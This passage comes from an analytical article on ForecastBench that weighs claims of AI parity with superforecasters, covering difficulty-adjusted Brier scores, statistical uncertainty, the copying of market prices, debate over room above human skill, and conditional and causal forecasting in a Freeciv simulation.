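Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates with figures from sources such as ACLED (a database of armed conflicts), the US economic database FRED, Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. A typical one is whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is now. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For these, forecasters also see the source's probability from ten days before the forecasts are due.

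The tournament leaderboard ranks systems on both kinds of question and lets developers use any tools, fine-tuning or combination of models. Systems join it 50 days after submission. Until then, they appear on a preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions and needs about ten days of results. This difference has caused confusion. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators declared that AI had matched them. By mid-April only one model still ranked above them, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

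### Adjusting for difficulty

The superforecasters and today's AI systems have answered different questions, so their plain Brier scores are not comparable. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of how hard each question was:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − difficulty of the question

On the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market gives an event 60%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 and the market's is 0.16, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did.

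The leaderboard then converts the average into a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores about 50. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recomputed the market scores from the benchmark's public code and data. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173, combined with the average difficulty of 0.0769 in August, gives an index of 75.6.

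In April the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The newer questions in the pool were harder for the market, which raised the average difficulty and lowered everyone's index. Index values from different months therefore can't be compared, although rankings from the same day can.

### From 2024 to the parity claim

When the benchmark started, the superforecasters ranked first and the public's median forecast ranked second, ahead of every language model. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the public had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. The best model by then, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

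In April 2026, the superforecasters still led the best AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Converted back to an adjusted score, the AI entrant's result is about +0.002, roughly level with the market price. In August, Cassi's system was at −0.022. This is a real improvement relative to the market, not a by-product of the changing index.

On July 16, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that several systems on the tournament board were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median, with one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The superforecasters still topped the table it published that day. Chance could easily explain Cassi's small deficit. The xAI and DeepMind systems trailed by about one standard error, which is weaker evidence of equality.

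On market questions alone, Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. On the preliminary board, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters. On August 11, Cassi still led on market questions, 76.6 to 75.6.

### How much the 2024 forecasts can support

Thirty-nine superforecasters took part in 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The overall score weights the two types equally, so the 57 market questions determine half of the superforecasters' score.

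This makes Cassi's lead on market questions very uncertain. Dominus gives a 95% interval of −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi's adjusted score and −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters'. If the two estimates are independent, their difference of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012. A lead would need to be about 0.024 to be significant, which is more than the superforecasters' margin over the market. Testing Cassi on more questions would help only a little, because the human sample would stay the same size.

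Cassi is also the best of several hundred entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent to a survey by the institute, who objected that with enough evaluations, some system will pass the human score by chance. The median superforecaster in that survey expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, but many doubted that this would mean much.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome of the comparison, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question on average, while even a basic client order at the company typically gets 16 or more. Research from the original tournaments found that teams do better than individuals. The 2024 median therefore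 probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* makes the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of several people is unfair. This was a reasonable point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

The difficulty adjustment could also mislead if beating the market were easier on hard questions and one side had received more of them. Dominus finds that the first condition holds, since the average entry does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%. But this pattern is much weaker among strong forecasters, and correcting for the mix of questions moves the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. In the institute's own simulations, rankings from the adjusted scores had a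 correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

Neither check accounts for changes in the markets. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because bots now trade in these markets, beating them by 0.017 is harder than it was, and the comparison understates the AI systems' skill. If prices in the newer markets are less accurate because fewer people trade there, the comparison overstates it.

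The institute concedes much of this. In its July announcement, it lists the old human forecasts first among its caveats, warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Its main response is a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which will also include new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. No results from that round seem to have been published by early October. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* predicts that a round with the same design will only produce human forecasts that become outdated in turn. The company wants a contest in which both sides update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen. *Not So Fast* also cites Metaculus's Pros as leading the bots "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but no longer in spring 2026.

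### Questions that suit machines

Forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up a series, finding how often it rises or falls, and repeating this hundreds of times without losing focus. Good Judgment adds that developers have had two years to study the question templates, which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024. The institute agrees that machines may have an advantage on dataset questions and regards market questions as a better test in some ways, since many require judgment about one-off events.

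Not all market questions depend on judgment. The institute's examples include whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing". Many others are nearly settled before anyone forecasts them. About half have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves forecasters little room to show judgment.

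### Starting from the market price

A system given the market price can copy it. The institute reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. In July 2026, Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were copying market prices.

Dominus calculated that copying the price shown in the prompt would score 70.9 on the index. Copying the more recent price from the due date, which a system with web access might find, would score 72.3.

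| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The market price evidently helps the institute's test models a great deal. They gain more than 16 points when given it, but still do worse than if they had repeated it. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market.

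But Cassi's score is too high for it to be only copying the market price. It may well start from the price and adjust it, as the superforecasters did. They also saw market prices in 2024, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". The comparison is therefore fair in this respect, but it measures how well each improves on a market price rather than how well each would forecast without one.

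It is less certain whether Cassi or the superforecasters beat the market. No entry beats it by a statistically significant margin after a correction for 527 tests. Without the correction, Cassi has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had named them before the analysis. This argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was at the top of the same leaderboard.

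The Financial Times tested forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, starting with November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied on market trackers, while the superforecasters did better. For example, they held at 100% before the September 2025 cut, when the market was in the low 90s. However, the test is small, with eight scheduled meetings a year, and moving from 93% to 100% on a cut that happens improves a Brier score by only 0.005.

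### Is there room above the best humans?

Even strong evidence of parity would not settle whether AI forecasters will become much better than people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that they will not. They argue that machines far outperform people only where a human limitation, such as slow calculation in chess, matters a great deal, and that few real-world tasks are like this. In forecasting, much of the error comes from chance in the events themselves. They believe that people are already close to the lowest achievable error, so AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

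The argument is that chance accounts for most of a trained human's Brier score, and the forecaster's own errors add little. But the part due to chance depends on what the forecaster knows, so better research can reduce it. In the earlier example, a bill has a 90% or a 50% chance of passing, depending on a small party's position. A forecaster who doesn't know that position can expect a score of 0.21 at best, while one who has found the article reporting it can expect 0.17. Some of the error that seems irreducible therefore comes from not having read enough, and machines can read a lot quickly. De Neufville describes Preseen's agent reading election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another.

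Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, first replied in July 2026 that he disagreed with the prediction but had found no decisive refutation. He proposed a test in which Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right if AI accuracy levels off near that of the best humans, and wrong if it keeps rising. He expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

In his fuller reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond top humans. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who had cited his own 2010 study of sports results and cinema takings. In that study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%, which suggests that little predictable variation was left. Alexander objects that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain. On the sports questions,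 the market's Brier score was 0.04 better than always guessing 50%. Metaculus's Pros beat that same baseline by 0.13, so world events have already proved much more predictable than sport.

He then estimates where AI might end up, on a scale where professional superforecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on Reeves's simple models, it reaches 56. If it improves on Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65. Both figures illustrate further progress, but they assume a gain and so are not evidence that one will happen. Samotsvety's existence is better evidence, because if one human team clearly beats professional superforecasters, the professionals were not at the limit. However, Alexander notes that the team's estimate of its own record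 is generous. A strong team is also the kind of opponent that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists forecasting among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. Parity with superforecasters does not falsify the forecasting prediction, because both sides expected AI to reach the human level and disagree about what comes next. Cassi's lead of 0.005 on market questions would hardly be meaningful even if it were certain, and many of ForecastBench's questions are not about geopolitics. To falsify the prediction, an AI system would have to beat a team of superforecasters who can talk to one another and use software, on political questions, by enough to matter to someone making a decision. No AI system has shown that it can do this in ForecastBench's 2024 round or in any Metaculus tournament so far.

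Some evidence suggests that the limit had not already been reached. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 market questions was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. If the difference is not luck, careful people could remove about a sixth of the market's error. Combining the AIA Forecaster's predictions with market prices also gave better forecasts than the prices alone. However, both results concern markets, so they are weaker evidence about how much error the best human teams leave.

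### Conditional and causal questions

Decision-makers often want to know what would follow from a choice. An ordinary question asks for the probability that unemployment will rise next year. A conditional question asks for that probability if a stimulus bill passes. A causal question asks what difference passing the bill would make. Statisticians write the three as P(*Y*), P(*Y* | *X*) and P(*Y* | do(*X*)), where do(*X*) means that someone makes *X* happen regardless of what would normally lead to it.

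The last two can have opposite implications. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession, and legislators have an 80% chance of passing the bill if there is one and a 10% chance otherwise. In either case, the bill lowers the risk of rising unemployment by ten percentage points.

| | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bill passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of rising unemployment with the bill | 60% | 10% |
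| Chance of rising unemployment without it | 70% | 20% |

Passing the bill lowers the risk of a recession from 35% to 25%. But recessions are more common when it passes, so the correct conditional forecast is 49% if it passes and 24% if it does not. A reader might wrongly conclude from these forecasts that the bill doubles the risk.

A proper score rewards the model for answering 49%, because that is how often unemployment rises when such bills pass. Training on outcomes therefore teaches the model the conditional probability, and it would lose reward by giving the causal answer of 25%.

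Even conditional forecasts take many questions to score. If a forecast is conditional on a bill passing and the bill fails, the question is void because nobody learns what would have happened. If the condition comes true one time in ten, collecting the roughly 340 outcomes needed to detect a ten-point error takes about 3,400 questions. The policies people most want to compare are often untried, and may never produce an outcome to score.

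In 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts Scott Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person. A new benchmark should measure this ability better.

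An agent could move towards causal answers by splitting a forecast into many conditional ones. In the example, it could forecast unemployment separately with and without a recession, then weight the two by today's 30% chance of recession. That gives the correct answers, 25% with the bill and 35% without it. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for a program. The method fails if the agent overlooks a factor that affects both the bill and the economy. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

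The institute's other approach uses a simulated world that can be run twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities and fight wars. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts its state up to 210 turns later. To create a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and continue the game from there. The condition always occurs because the researchers impose it, and the outcome is available at once.

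All nine models in a first trial did better on average when told about the change, by 0.013 to 0.062. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely moved with conditional wording that changed nothing (0.165 compared with 0.169), but it rose to 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to the content of the condition and not just to the phrasing. However, a score of 0.360 is worse than the model would get by answering 50% every time.

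The researchers could also replay the same starting position many times with different random numbers and score a forecast against how often the event happened. This would remove most of the luck that makes single outcomes a noisy reward. But they describe the causal questions as a demonstration, and Freeciv's fixed rules and scripted opponents are much simpler than a legislature, so skill at forecasting the game may not carry over to forecasting a real bill's effects.
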